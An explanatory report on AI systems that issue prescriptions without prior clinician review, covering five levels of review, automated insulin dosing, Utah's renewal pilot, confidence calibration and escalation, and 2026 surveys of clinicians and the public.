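# Automated prescribing by AI systems: which decisions patients and clinicians would accept without human review

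## What an AI-issued prescription is

Automated prescribing is the use of software to decide whether a patient should have a medicine and to issue the prescription. Computers have supported prescribing for decades, mainly by warning about allergies, doses and drug interactions while a doctor or nurse made the decision. Newer systems can question the patient, check the pharmacy record, decide whether to prescribe and send the order to a pharmacy. Utah has been testing this for renewals with the company Doctronic since January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* describes the test as the first of its kind. The test runs under a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a state suspends specific rules for a specific company, for a limited time and on agreed conditions.

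An AI-issued prescription is one that software decides to issue and that reaches a pharmacy without a clinician first reading the case. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave US prescribers almost the same definition in a survey: AI that can issue prescriptions "without a physician reviewing each individual decision". The term as used here covers any kind of software, from a fixed set of rules to a large language model.

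### Diagnosis and prescription

A prescription is an order that entitles a pharmacist to dispense a particular medicine to a particular patient, at a stated dose and quantity. It is valid only if it comes from someone legally authorised to prescribe, and the rules on who is authorised vary by state and country.

A diagnosis is a conclusion about what is wrong with the patient, and someone must still decide what to do about it. A patient diagnosed with high blood pressure may be given tablets, advice about salt, or an appointment for a second reading in a month. If software made the diagnosis and it is wrong, whoever chooses among those options may notice the error. No such decision follows a prescription, so if it is wrong, the patient takes the medicine unless the pharmacist catches the error.

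Software can already screen for diabetic eye disease without an eye specialist looking at the images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, and it can threaten sight before any symptom appears. In autonomous screening, clinic staff photograph the retina and software analyses the images and returns a result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in April 2018. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, calls it the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the agency allowed onto the market, in *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore® (formerly known as IDx-DR)*. EyeArt came second. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, it reports in under 60 seconds whether an adult has disease that warrants referral or threatens sight, and it is indicated only for adults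 not previously diagnosed with more than mild retinopathy. A third product, AEYE-DS, works with a handheld camera, as HCPLive's *FDA Authorizes Autonomous AI for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reported in 2024.

FDA's product database, *TPLC*, lists current clearances for all three makers. The governing regulation is in *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* on eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules (text current to August 2026). It places the software in class II, the middle of three risk classes. It also calls the software a "prescription" device, a term that concerns who may order or use it and does not give it power to prescribe. The label must warn that the output is "a screening diagnosis only", that the patient needs advice to seek follow-up care, and that the device "does not treat the screened disease". A positive result therefore leads to an examination, and an eye specialist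 decides about treatment.

The same regulation requires makers to report sensitivity (the share of diseased patients whom the test finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it clears). Makers can calculate these figures because an expert can examine the same eye and say whether disease is present. Prescribing cannot be checked as directly, because two competent doctors may choose different drugs for the same patient. One substitute is the agreement rate, the share of the software's decisions that a reviewing clinician would also have made. A high agreement rate is somewhat reassuring, but it does not measure what happened to the patients.

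### Five levels of review

Arrangements for checking a prescribing system fall into five levels, which a single case can illustrate. A 58-year-old man has taken 10 mg of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, every day for three years. His doctor made the diagnosis and chose the drug. He has four tablets left and his prescription has run out, so he asks for more.

The first level is decision support, in which software provides information or recommendations and a clinician decides and signs. The software might flag that the man's last potassium test is 14 months old, which matters because lisinopril can raise potassium. His doctor reads the record and considers the warning before she writes the prescription, so she has reviewed the case before the pharmacist dispenses anything.

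At the second level, the software drafts the prescription and the clinician signs it. The man answers questions on his phone, the software compares his answers with the pharmacy record, and a completed renewal appears in the doctor's queue. This is still prior review, meaning that a clinician checks the software's decision before it reaches the pharmacy. But if she has sixty drafts waiting, she may only glance at each one before signing, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, makes her less likely to catch a bad draft. Her signature shows that she took responsibility for the prescription, but it is weaker evidence that she read the case. To reduce the risk from automation bias, LaRocco and colleagues propose that software show no recommendation when a case lies outside the range of its training data.

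At the third level, conditional autonomy, the software completes the prescription and a physician can accept, change or veto it. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, call this a "doctor-in-the-loop" design. Members of the same team had already tried it in transplant medicine, where a model prescribed a drug to prevent a severe immune complication and physicians kept the final say. A prescription at this level counts as AI-issued only if nobody has read it before it goes out. For the man with four tablets left, that depends on whether the renewal waits for his doctor's response. If it does, she has at least had it in front of her. If it goes out automatically unless she objects within an hour, she may spend that hour with other patients and not read it.

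At the fourth level, retrospective review, a clinician checks the decision after the software has sent the prescription. The man could have his tablets by noon on Monday, before any clinician has read his case, and a reviewer could open the file on Thursday. The reviewer can still telephone him and correct a mistake, and a three-day delay will usually do little harm if he has already taken the tablet for three years. The same delay would be far more serious with the first dose of an antibiotic to which he is allergic. If reviewers read only a sample of cases rather than every one, they can still find a recurring fault in the software, but this gives little protection to any one patient, whose file will probably never be read.

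At the fifth level there is no routine review, so nobody reads the man's case unless something prompts it, such as a complaint, a call from the pharmacist or an injury. The main protection left is escalation, in which the software stops and passes the case to a clinician. Escalation can happen at the other levels too, but here it determines whether a clinician sees the case at all. Some triggers are fixed rules. For example, if the man reports swollen lips, a known and occasionally dangerous reaction to lisinopril, the case should go to a clinician regardless of how certain the rest of the software's assessment is.

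Other triggers depend on the software's own confidence, and these work only if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that 95% of the decisions it makes with 95% confidence are correct. Suppose a system escalates every decision below 95% confidence and acts on the rest. If only 80 of every 100 decisions it acts on are right, it issues 20 wrong prescriptions where its confidence figures imply no more than five. LaRocco and colleagues cite research that found overconfidence in large language models in particular, so a threshold based on such a model's unadjusted confidence may protect patients much less than it appears to.

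A pharmacist handles the prescription at all five levels and can refuse it or ring the prescriber. But the pharmacist usually sees only the order and the dispensing history, not the consultation notes or blood tests, and so can miss problems that only the full case would show. A programme may also move between levels over time, as Utah's plan does, so a statement that a system "prescribes autonomously" needs to specify the level and the date.

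### Renewing, changing, starting and stopping

What the software has to decide matters as much as who checks it. A renewal continues a medicine already prescribed to the same patient, at the same dose. (American sources often call this a refill, though strictly a refill is a further supply that the original prescription allows.) When the man asks for more lisinopril, most of the clinical work has already been done. A doctor has established that he has high blood pressure and that it needs a drug, and three years of use suggest that he tolerates this one. The software has to find out whether anything has changed, such as a new medicine, a new illness, a side effect or a gradual rise in blood pressure. The renewal otherwise relies on the earlier human diagnosis. Utah's programme works this way: according to Fierce Healthcare, a licensed practitioner has already prescribed every medicine that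 the software may renew.

Because a renewal relies on the original diagnosis, it repeats any error in that diagnosis. A renewal request is also one of the ordinary occasions when a doctor reconsiders whether the patient still needs the drug. Software that asks only about changes since last time will not usually reassess that need.

A new prescription starts a medicine that the patient is not already taking, and it requires a diagnosis or a judgement of need. Three years earlier, the same man might have had only one high reading from a machine in a shop. Someone would have had to decide whether the reading was reliable, whether a kidney or hormonal problem was causing it, whether to treat it, and with what. If software makes all these decisions and sends the order, diagnosis and treatment become a single step. The patient loses the protection that retinal screening provides, where a person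 receives the result and decides what to do about it. A mistaken diagnosis may go unnoticed, because the output is a prescription for a reasonable drug at a reasonable dose.

Changing a dose falls between the two. The diagnosis stays the same, but someone must judge whether the current dose is wrong and by how much. If the man's blood pressure is 160 on 10 mg, he may need double the dose, or he may have been skipping tablets.

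Stopping a medicine is often the cautious choice, but some drugs are dangerous to stop abruptly. Suddenly stopping clonidine, another blood-pressure medicine, can cause a sharp rebound in blood pressure. A system that refuses a renewal and does nothing further has in practice stopped the treatment, since the man would run out of tablets in four days. Refusing to renew a long-term medicine is safe only if the system also escalates the request to someone who will deal with it in time.

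Within each kind of decision, the risk depends on both the drug and the patient. A drug's risk depends on how small the margin is between a useful and a harmful dose, how quickly harm appears, whether it is reversible, and whether people misuse the medicine. The 10 mg of lisinopril that suits this man could injure a foetus in a pregnant woman, or raise potassium to a dangerous level in someone with failing kidneys. A list of "low-risk medicines" therefore needs to specify the patients it applies to. LaRocco and colleagues' survey asked separately about new prescriptions and renewals, high-risk and low-risk drugs, and medically complex and non-complex patients.

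### Automated insulin delivery

In diabetes treatment, software already changes drug doses without a clinician reading each decision. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and must supply it themselves. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death. An automated system combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that controls the pump. The FDA order that created the device class for these controllers, *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), describes the controller as a device that calculates drug doses and commands a connected pump to deliver them.

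The Omnipod 6 algorithm, which FDA (2026) cleared on 29 June, is a recent example. Every five minutes, or 288 times a day, it reads sensor data, predicts glucose over the next hour and calculates a very small dose, which the pump delivers. If sensor readings stop arriving for 20 minutes, the system falls back to a background rate no higher than the lower of the patient's programmed rate and the rate based on past use.

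This is therefore the fifth level of review for dose changes, in daily use at home. It differs from an AI-issued prescription because the algorithm itself "requires a prescription". A clinician has diagnosed diabetes, chosen insulin and judged the patient suitable for the device. The 2022 order requires makers to have a training plan, which may include information to help prescribers choose suitable patients. The software adjusts the dose of one drug towards a glucose target within a fixed range. It cannot start a second drug or change the diagnosis.

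Much of the safety of an AI-issued prescription depends on which patient receives it, even when the drug and the algorithm are the same. FDA (2025) cleared DBLG2, an insulin-dosing app for people with type 1 diabetes aged 12 and over, with warnings that nobody had tested it in pregnant women, people on dialysis or people who have trouble sensing low blood sugar. The app is also unsuitable for anyone who cannot stay in contact with a healthcare provider.

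Users have been handing over more of the dosing to automated systems. DBLG2 still requires the patient to confirm each calculated mealtime dose, which is why engineers call such systems "hybrid". According to the FDA, the iLet pump starts from the user's body weight and needs no other dosing settings. In Europe, CamAPS Liberty requires no manual mealtime doses or carbohydrate counting, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*. Its algorithm received the European CE mark in January 2026.

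The trial behind the Omnipod 6 clearance gives some idea of the evidence regulators accept. Insulet, the manufacturer, enrolled 132 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes and had them use the new system and its predecessor for four weeks each, in random order. The new system was no worse on time spent with dangerously low glucose, and no participant had a severe episode of low blood sugar. In a further phase of four to six weeks, participants gave themselves nearly 50% fewer manual doses, again without a worse result for low glucose. The trial measured physical effects on patients, which an agreement rate cannot do, but it was a short comparison of two algorithms and does not show how either compares with a clinician setting the doses.

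That evidence applies poorly to the man taking lisinopril. A glucose sensor shows the effect of a bad insulin dose within minutes or hours, so the algorithm can reduce the next one. After mistakenly renewing a blood-pressure drug, the software may receive no new information until the next request, perhaps three months later.

Insulin controllers remain class II devices. According to the FDA's *Product Classification*, their makers usually bring them to market through a 510(k) notification, which shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency has also extended automated dosing to adults with type 2 diabetes. However, LaRocco and colleagues reported in 2026 that the FDA had cleared no autonomous prescribing service.

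## Surveys of prescribing clinicians

Nearly all clinicians surveyed about autonomous prescribing have never worked with it. Their answers still show what they would accept today, as long as they are told whether a person reviews each case before the AI prescribes. LaRocco and colleagues asked US prescribers directly about prescribing without that review, but the much larger surveys of 2026 did not.

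### Support among US prescribers

LaRocco and colleagues sent an online questionnaire through mailing lists at several institutions and analysed the answers of 136 people licensed to prescribe in the United States: 102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and four physician assistants. The largest specialties were internal medicine (36 respondents), surgery (17), paediatrics (15) and family medicine (13). About three-quarters of respondents had full independent authority to prescribe, and 86% already used some form of AI at work.

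Each respondent answered eight versions of a question asking whether they would support, oppose or feel neutral about AI agents "operating as prescribers without requiring clinician sign-off". The table shows the share who chose "support" for each combination of decision, drug and patient.

| Decision | Non-complex patient | Medically complex patient |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal, low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
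| Renewal, high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, low-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |

Thirty-two respondents supported low-risk renewals for non-complex patients, and 19 supported them for complex patients. Each of the other six combinations had at most about seven supporters, and more than 83% of respondents opposed it.

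Support fell from 23.5% for renewing a low-risk drug to 5% or less for starting one, even though the drug is no more dangerous in the second case. The difference is that the software must judge whether a new patient needs the drug at all, and hardly anyone in the sample would leave that judgement to it. Support was just as low for renewing high-risk drugs, so an existing diagnosis was not enough on its own.

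The man who wants more lisinopril probably belongs in the top left cell of the table, but respondents could disagree because the questionnaire didn't define "low-risk" or "medically complex" or give examples. A family doctor who routinely renews lisinopril may consider it low-risk, while a kidney specialist who regularly sees dangerous potassium levels may not. The 23.5% therefore measures support for whichever drugs each respondent had in mind.

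Because only 136 people responded, chance could have shifted the figure considerably. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is 1.96 × √(0.235 × 0.765/136), or about 7 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 16% to 31%, a minority even at the upper end. For the combinations with 5% support, the upper end is about 10%.

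The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample of all US prescribers, but most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system. Colleagues in one system share an electronic record, a policy on renewals and experience with the same hospital software, so their opinions are likely to be more alike than those of 136 prescribers chosen at random. More replies from the same system would reduce the calculated margin of error without making the sample more representative.

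As a rough illustration, suppose that working in the same system accounts for just 2% of the variation in clinicians' answers, and treat all 136 as colleagues. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (135 × 0.02), or 3.7, and the range for the 23.5% widens to between about 10% and 37%. The true share could be smaller or larger than 2%.

Recruiting by mailing list also favours people with strong views, who are more likely to open a survey on a controversial subject. LaRocco and colleagues think this made their results somewhat too negative. The mix of specialties also matters, because internists and family doctors, who write a large share of long-term renewals, made up only 36% of the sample. The sample also included nine anaesthetists and three radiologists.

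Some of the 67 written comments help explain why even low-risk renewals had so little support. One respondent pointed out that practices use renewal requests to track when patients are due for follow-up, so a clinician who never receives the request may not notice that a patient is due. Another wrote that medical records are often incomplete or out of date and that software relying on them alone would inherit those faults. Others worried that drug or technology companies might influence the recommendations. The most common worry was that clinicians would be blamed for the software's mistakes.

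### Escalation and the confidence threshold

LaRocco and colleagues also asked how much a rule that escalates low-confidence cases would affect respondents' willingness to permit AI prescribing. Of the 135 who answered, 67.4% chose the strongest of four options, that they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without such a rule. In total, 84.4% chose either that option or "somewhat".

The two-thirds of clinicians who would not allow AI prescribing without escalation may not all accept it with escalation. The four options did not include opposing AI prescribing under all conditions, so the strongest option was the closest match for anyone who held that view. LaRocco and colleagues did not repeat the eight support questions with escalation in place, so nobody knows how many of the 104 respondents who withheld support for the easiest renewals would have changed their minds. Their suggestion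 that such safeguards would raise adoption is plausible but untested.

The definition respondents read called the escalation mechanism "calibrated" but described only a threshold. The 67.4% is therefore good evidence that clinicians want the software to stop and hand over doubtful cases, but weaker evidence that they considered whether the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

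A follow-up question asked respondents to rate the safety of a calibrated and an uncalibrated system on a five-point scale, on which 3 meant "about the same" as a system with no escalation at all. The calibrated system averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so on average clinicians thought a badly calibrated threshold was less safe than having none. This view is plausible, since a doctor who believes that the threshold catches the doubtful cases will look less hard at the rest. However, "uncalibrated" sounds like a fault, and some respondents may have rated that system lower because of the label.

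In a hypothetical example, a clinic receives 1,000 renewal requests. The software sends 200 to a clinician because its confidence is too low, and issues the other 800 with a stated confidence of 98%. If the software is well calibrated, 16 of those 800 prescriptions (2%) are wrong. If it is right only 93% of the time, 56 are wrong. Clinicians see the same 200 escalated cases and the same 98% on the screen in both situations, but 40 more patients receive a wrong prescription when the software is poorly calibrated.

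Retrospective review could expose the difference if reviewers read enough cases. A reviewer who reads a random 50 of the 800 should expect to find one error in the first clinic and three or four in the second. Because these numbers are small, chance can hide the problem, and the reviewer has roughly a one-in-eight chance of finding no more than one error in the second clinic. Once reviewers have measured the true rate, engineers can correct the stated confidence. If the clinic still requires 98%, fewer requests will then pass the threshold and more will go to clinicians, reducing the time the software saves.

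Good calibration on average can also hide a problem in one group of patients. Suppose seven of the first clinic's 16 errors were among 700 patients with healthy kidneys and nine were among 100 patients with kidney disease. The software is right 98% of the time overall, as stated, but its error rate is 1% for patients with healthy kidneys and 9% for those with kidney disease. The clinic would have to check calibration separately for each group in which the drug behaves differently.

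All of this assumes that someone can tell which prescriptions were wrong. A renewal is usually judged wrong because a clinician who reads the case afterwards disagrees with the decision. A system tuned to match those judgements is calibrated to agreement with clinicians, so it has the same weakness as the agreement rate.

Choosing the threshold is partly a question of values, because a lower one saves clinicians' time but lets more errors through. Only 5.3% of respondents wanted the AI company to choose it. Another 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body with several kinds of member, though none of these options had a majority by itself. LaRocco and colleagues found no clear differences by specialty, experience or familiarity with AI on their main questions, including the one on escalation, but the groups were too small to rule them out.

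### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Software's prescribing recommendations can be uncertain because the medical question has no single right answer, or because the training data included too few similar patients. Statisticians call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. More training data can reduce only the second. If a woman has newly diagnosed high blood pressure and no other illness, the uncertainty is aleatoric, since several types of drug would be a reasonable first choice. Epistemic uncertainty is more likely for a man with a transplanted kidney and a rare metabolic disorder.

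LaRocco and colleagues described an ambiguous case and an unfamiliar case to respondents without using the technical names, and asked what the screen should show when the software escalates a new prescription. For the ambiguous case, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing drugs with the software's relative confidence in each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data. For the unfamiliar case, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted only the data. When asked directly, 59.8% said the two cases needed fundamentally different approaches, while 22.7% would review both the same way.

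The shift makes sense. A comparison helps the doctor choose among several defensible drugs. But when the software has data on few similar patients, its list of options is closer to a guess, and automation bias could lead a busy doctor to choose the drug at the top. Still, fewer than half of respondents wanted the software to withhold its suggestions even then, so the survey only partly supports the proposal that it should always do so.

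Both scenarios start after the software has stopped and referred the case to a human. With an unfamiliar patient, that step is the most likely to fail, because an overconfident model can report 98% confidence about a kind of patient almost absent from its training data. A confidence threshold would not stop such a case. Catching it requires a separate test of whether the patient resembles those in the training data, or a rule that excludes such patients from the programme. In an appendix on counterarguments, LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that real cases often mix the two kinds of uncertainty, and that narrow limits on what the software may do might protect patients instead. They reply that once software has authority to prescribe, someone must still be able to inspect how certain it was about each decision.

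### Physicians in China

The survey of Chinese physicians by Zhang and colleagues is about 20 times as large, and its result appears to be the opposite. Of 2,708 respondents, 78% expected to be ready to use drug-prescribing AI within five years.

The research team chose 14 provinces with a wide range of incomes and then 76 hospitals within them. It first picked well-known regional hospitals, which invited smaller partner hospitals to join. Administrators at each hospital invited internists and surgeons of three ranks. Between May and September 2025, 3,493 physicians started the survey. The team excluded 271 who did not finish, 278 who finished in under three minutes and 236 whose answers failed basic checks.

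This design reached far more places than an American mailing list, but it did not produce a random sample of Chinese doctors. Three-quarters of respondents worked in top-tier hospitals, which handle 52% of the country's hospital admissions, and fewer than 7% worked in community centres, the lowest tier. Zhang and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to primary care.

Every participant watched a 50-second video before answering. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) includes the script as part of the survey plan. In the script, the software uses the patient's data to prescribe a medicine, and the prescription goes ahead automatically if the physician thinks it "safe, reasonable, and economical". According to a caption, the physician has reviewed the prescription and has not vetoed it.

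Respondents had therefore just heard prior review described. The 78% figure measures their readiness for that arrangement and cannot be taken as consent to AI-issued prescriptions.

The wording of the question also matters because physicians had to make a forecast. They completed a sentence about when they anticipated becoming ready to use AI to prescribe a drug, with options from one year or less to more than ten years, or never. A doctor who dislikes the idea but expects the hospital to install the software anyway might well answer "3.1 to 5 years". Even more respondents, 82%, expected their hospital to be ready within five years.

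Zhang and colleagues also report that 66% of respondents preferred conditional to full autonomy, but they inferred this from a question that described neither arrangement. Physicians had to say whether it mattered more to them that a medical AI system "is efficacious in delivering what it promises" or that it "does not affect my autonomy as a physician". About 66% chose their own autonomy. The question did not mention prescriptions, vetoes or review, although it is reasonable to suppose that these doctors would want to keep a veto over prescriptions. The other 34% cared more about whether the software worked, but a doctor could choose that answer and still insist on reading every case.

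When asked to identify the first settings where prescribing software would be useful, 74% of respondents chose cases with standard treatment guidelines, 55% chose decisions on whether to continue a patient's current therapy, 44% chose decisions that involve many variables, and 24% chose situations in which waiting for a human could cause a critical delay. Only 11% chose staff shortages, and fewer than 2% said there was no suitable setting. Respondents could choose more than one setting, so the 45% who did not choose continuing therapy did not necessarily object to using the software for that decision.

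The 44% for decisions with many variables is surprising next to the American results, where support for low-risk renewals fell when the patient was medically complex. Whether a doctor reviews each case probably explains much of the difference. Software that can weigh 50 measurements at once is most useful to a reviewing doctor in cases where the doctor struggles to do so, but the same complexity makes unnoticed errors more likely when no doctor is checking.

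Chinese physicians ranked the software's convenience in daily work and proven effectiveness well above explainability, clear governance and openness about technical details. 48% said that developers should use data from patients similar to their own, which would reduce the number of unfamiliar cases, and 47% wanted an explanation whenever the software disagreed with them.

Zhang and colleagues sorted respondents into "optimists" and "pragmatists" by their answers. The split was almost exactly even in the full sample, but across 1,000 random resamples the average share of optimists rose to about 65% and varied widely, so the boundary between the groups is not very stable. The link with experience was more stable. Physicians who rated themselves as good at using medical AI had about three times the odds of being optimists. The team concludes that lack of exposure causes caution, but a survey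 taken at one time cannot rule out that optimists are more likely to seek out the software.

### Other surveys from 2026

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians across many specialties and regions. It ran from 15 January to 2 February, just as Utah's test was starting. The published report contains no results on software that issues or renews prescriptions. LaRocco and colleagues cite the survey to support their view that autonomous AI is unlikely to operate without at least nominal sign-off from a clinician, but none of its published questions was directly about that.

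The survey's most relevant results concern the conditions under which physicians would adopt AI tools in general. About 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and effectiveness and monitor it over time. When physicians ranked seven possible regulatory actions, they placed clear rules on liability highest on average. In their own practice, 55% wanted a say in adoption decisions and another 30% wanted to be responsible for them. Most (68%) were comfortable with patients asking AI about medicines and side effects, but answering those questions is very different from deciding who should take a medicine.

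The American Medical Association also reports that over 80% of physicians use AI professionally. That total includes 72% who named at least one use and 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, and only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. An American doctor who "uses AI" may therefore have little experience of software that makes clinical recommendations, and probably has none of software that acts on them.

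Doximity, an online network for health professionals, surveyed 3,151 of its US physician members between November 2025 and January 2026. According to TechTarget's *Survey*, 63% were using AI in January, up from 47% in April 2025, and 71% named accuracy and reliability as their top concern. These results are about AI use in general, not prescribing specifically.

In a survey of 1,007 clinicians by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI making healthcare decisions that a doctor could override (Thompson, 2026). The headline, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, presents this as the doctors' own comfort, but the figure is their guess about their patients' comfort. The doctors may be more comfortable than they think their patients are, or less. Among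 primary care doctors, 78% already used AI to look up information about medicines, which is decision support rather than automated prescribing.

### Why the American and Chinese results differ

The 78% in China and the 23.5% in the United States are largely not comparable as measures of physicians' willingness to let software prescribe. The Chinese physicians had been told that a doctor would check each prescription, while the Americans were asked about prescribing with no sign-off.

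No survey of clinicians has asked the same people about AI prescribing both with and without human review, but a survey of the public has. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) found that 17% of US adults were open to AI ordering prescription refills on its own, and another 53% were open to it if a human did a final review. That 53-point difference within a single country is about as large as the 55-point gap between the two groups of clinicians. Review could therefore account for most of the gap, although patients and clinicians may react differently. The time frame probably contributes too, since the American clinicians said whether they supported the idea at all and the Chinese clinicians said when they expected to be ready.

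The samples and survey settings probably widened the gap further. The Americans volunteered through a mailing list, and critics may have been more likely to take part. In China, the introductory video linked the subject to the government's next five-year plan and to "new productivity gains". Moderators were in the room, and hospital administrators knew who attended, although answers were anonymous and nobody was paid. Shen and colleagues, who had built the prescribing model for the transplant trial, wrote that the findings could help to "nudge" less receptive physicians. This setting was more encouraging than an email from a stranger, though it did not amount to pressure to give a particular answer.

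Dropouts cannot explain the Chinese result. Even if all 785 physicians who gave up or failed the quality checks had been unwilling, 2,117 of the original 3,493 (61%) would still have expected to be ready within five years. It is harder to put a similar limit on the size of the effect of the video and the setting, because every respondent experienced them.

Differences between the two countries may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues cite an international survey in which most people in China said they were willing to trust AI, while people in many other countries were less willing. American clinicians may also be less accepting because they fear being blamed for the software's errors. Experience with AI is a less likely explanation, since 85% of the Chinese sample had used medical AI and 86% of the American sample used some form of AI at work, although the two questions were not identical.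 National attitudes can't be separated from the effects of wording and recruitment until both groups are given the same questionnaire.

The two surveys agree most on continuing an existing treatment. More than half of the Chinese physicians named it as a good place to begin automated prescribing, and low-risk renewals were the only decisions for which the American sample showed more than trivial support. The surveys differ on new prescriptions. The most popular choice in China, cases with standard guidelines, can include starting a drug, while at most about one in 20 American respondents would let software start even a low-risk drug. But the Chinese physicians assumed a doctor could still notice a mistaken diagnosis before the patient took anything, so their support for guideline-based prescribing does not show that they would accept it without human review.

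## Surveys of patients and the public

Few pollsters have asked the public about software that prescribes. Three national polls of American adults in 2026 came closest, and in all three most people wanted a human involved. Pew Research Center found that 17% of adults were open to AI ordering refills on its own, not far from the 23.5% of US prescribers who supported renewing low-risk drugs for non-complex patients without review.

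Polls measure stated acceptance, which is what people say about a service they have not yet been offered, rather than revealed acceptance, which is what they do once it is offered. A woman who tells a pollster she would never let an AI system renew her prescription may still use one if she runs out on a Sunday, and a man who likes the idea may back out when he is asked for his medical history.

### Polls that mention medicines

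In June 2026, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from a panel that Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*, describes as nationally representative and randomly selected. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points. For each of eight healthcare tasks, respondents could say they were open to AI doing it alone, open to it only with a final human review, or not open to it. For "ordering prescription refills", 70% were open to AI doing the task, most of them only with human review, and 21% were not open to it.

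The West Health-Gallup poll of 5,330 adults, which Thompson reported, included a broader question about AI making medication decisions from a patient's medical history. Only 11% were comfortable with no doctor involved. The share was 49% if a doctor could override the decision, and 45% if a doctor decided with some help from AI. The shares total more than 100%, so some people were comfortable with more than one arrangement.

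Fewer people were comfortable with a doctor deciding than with AI deciding subject to an override, which is odd because the doctor has more control in the first case. The word "override" may have reassured people by suggesting that mistakes could be corrected. But *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the condition as a clinician being able to "review and override" the decision, and a doctor who is able to review a case may never do so. The 49% could therefore include some people who would accept an AI-issued prescription that is reviewed only afterwards, though most probably imagined the doctor checking first.

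| Task | Poll | Accept AI with no human check | Accept AI with human review or override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering refills | Pew Research Center | 17% | 53% |
| Medication decisions | Thompson | 11% | 49% |
| Analysing or reviewing scans | Pew Research Center | 6% | 60% |
| Reviewing scans | Thompson | 13% | 53% |
| Making a diagnosis | Pew Research Center | 3% | 47% |

Gallup found more support than Pew for AI reading medical images on its own (13% against 6%), but less for AI handling medicines on its own (11% against 17%). If Gallup's question simply drew more favourable answers, it should have done so for medicines too. The reversal is likely because Gallup's "medication decisions" can include starting a drug, while Pew asked only about refills. The public may therefore separate renewals from other prescribing, as the American prescribers did, although comparing two differently worded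 polls provides only weak evidence of this.

For the third poll, *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), Verasight asked 1,000 adults in early May to tick the tasks for which they would "only trust a human healthcare provider versus an AI agent". The most common choice was adjusting medicines (62.9%), followed by addressing concerns about medicines (57.5%). Of all respondents, 53.3% ticked "telling you whether your medicine is necessary" and 31.8% ticked dietary advice. The 37.1% who did not tick adjusting medicines would not necessarily let an AI agent do it, because they may have left the box blank out of indifference or haste.

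Verasight's list did not include prescription renewal. The closest item was whether a patient needs a medicine they already have, which a doctor may also consider when handling a renewal. Just over half of the sample would leave that judgement only to a human. Even more would do so for dose changes, perhaps because patients can take advice about necessity to their doctor, whereas a dose change directly alters the medicine they take.

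In *Should GenAI be allowed to provide care without human oversight*, Pearl informally polled readers of his website about Utah's programme by name. Nearly half supported it outright or with some reservations, and 11% opposed it entirely. People who follow a physician's writing on generative AI are not a cross-section of patients, so the poll is weak evidence of public opinion. Pearl's account also describes Utah's renewals as happening "all without human oversight", but *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians check the software's work at first.

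### Whether people see a refill as a decision

Some of the 17% in Pew's poll may have thought they were approving an administrative task. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), an analysis of the same June survey, groups refills with appointment scheduling as "behind-the-scenes administrative activities". In a related question, Pew asked about half of the sample whether a provider should tell patients if AI is being used to "order prescription refills from a pharmacy" (Pew Research Center, 2026, questionnaire). To many people, that phrase would suggest collecting a supply that a doctor has already approved.

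Of the 1,737 people asked, 64% wanted to be told if AI ordered refills, compared with 81% for diagnosis and 56% for scheduling. A quarter said they didn't need to be told about refills, while 10% said the same about diagnosis.

Only 13% of Pew's full sample were open to AI taking notes on its own during an appointment, slightly fewer than would let it order refills. This may be further evidence that people did not see a refill as a clinical decision, since a wrong prescription usually threatens a patient sooner than a wrong note does. Privacy concerns could also explain the difference, because note-taking software listens to the whole conversation.

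Pew's question did not mention the clinical checks involved in an AI-issued renewal, escalation, or limits on which drugs the software could renew. Reading about the checks might have frightened some respondents, and reading about escalation and the drug limits might have reassured others. The 17% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of support for a service like Utah's.

### Surveys about diagnosis

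Much of the other evidence concerns diagnosis. For *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, Kirchberger (2026) surveyed 524 US adults in November 2025. The survey asked which of three arrangements, all involving a doctor, they would "trust the most" if they needed "a complex diagnosis". Most (62.8%) chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise, 26.7% chose a doctor who diagnoses first and then uses AI to confirm, and 7.8% chose AI diagnosing first with a doctor reviewing the result.

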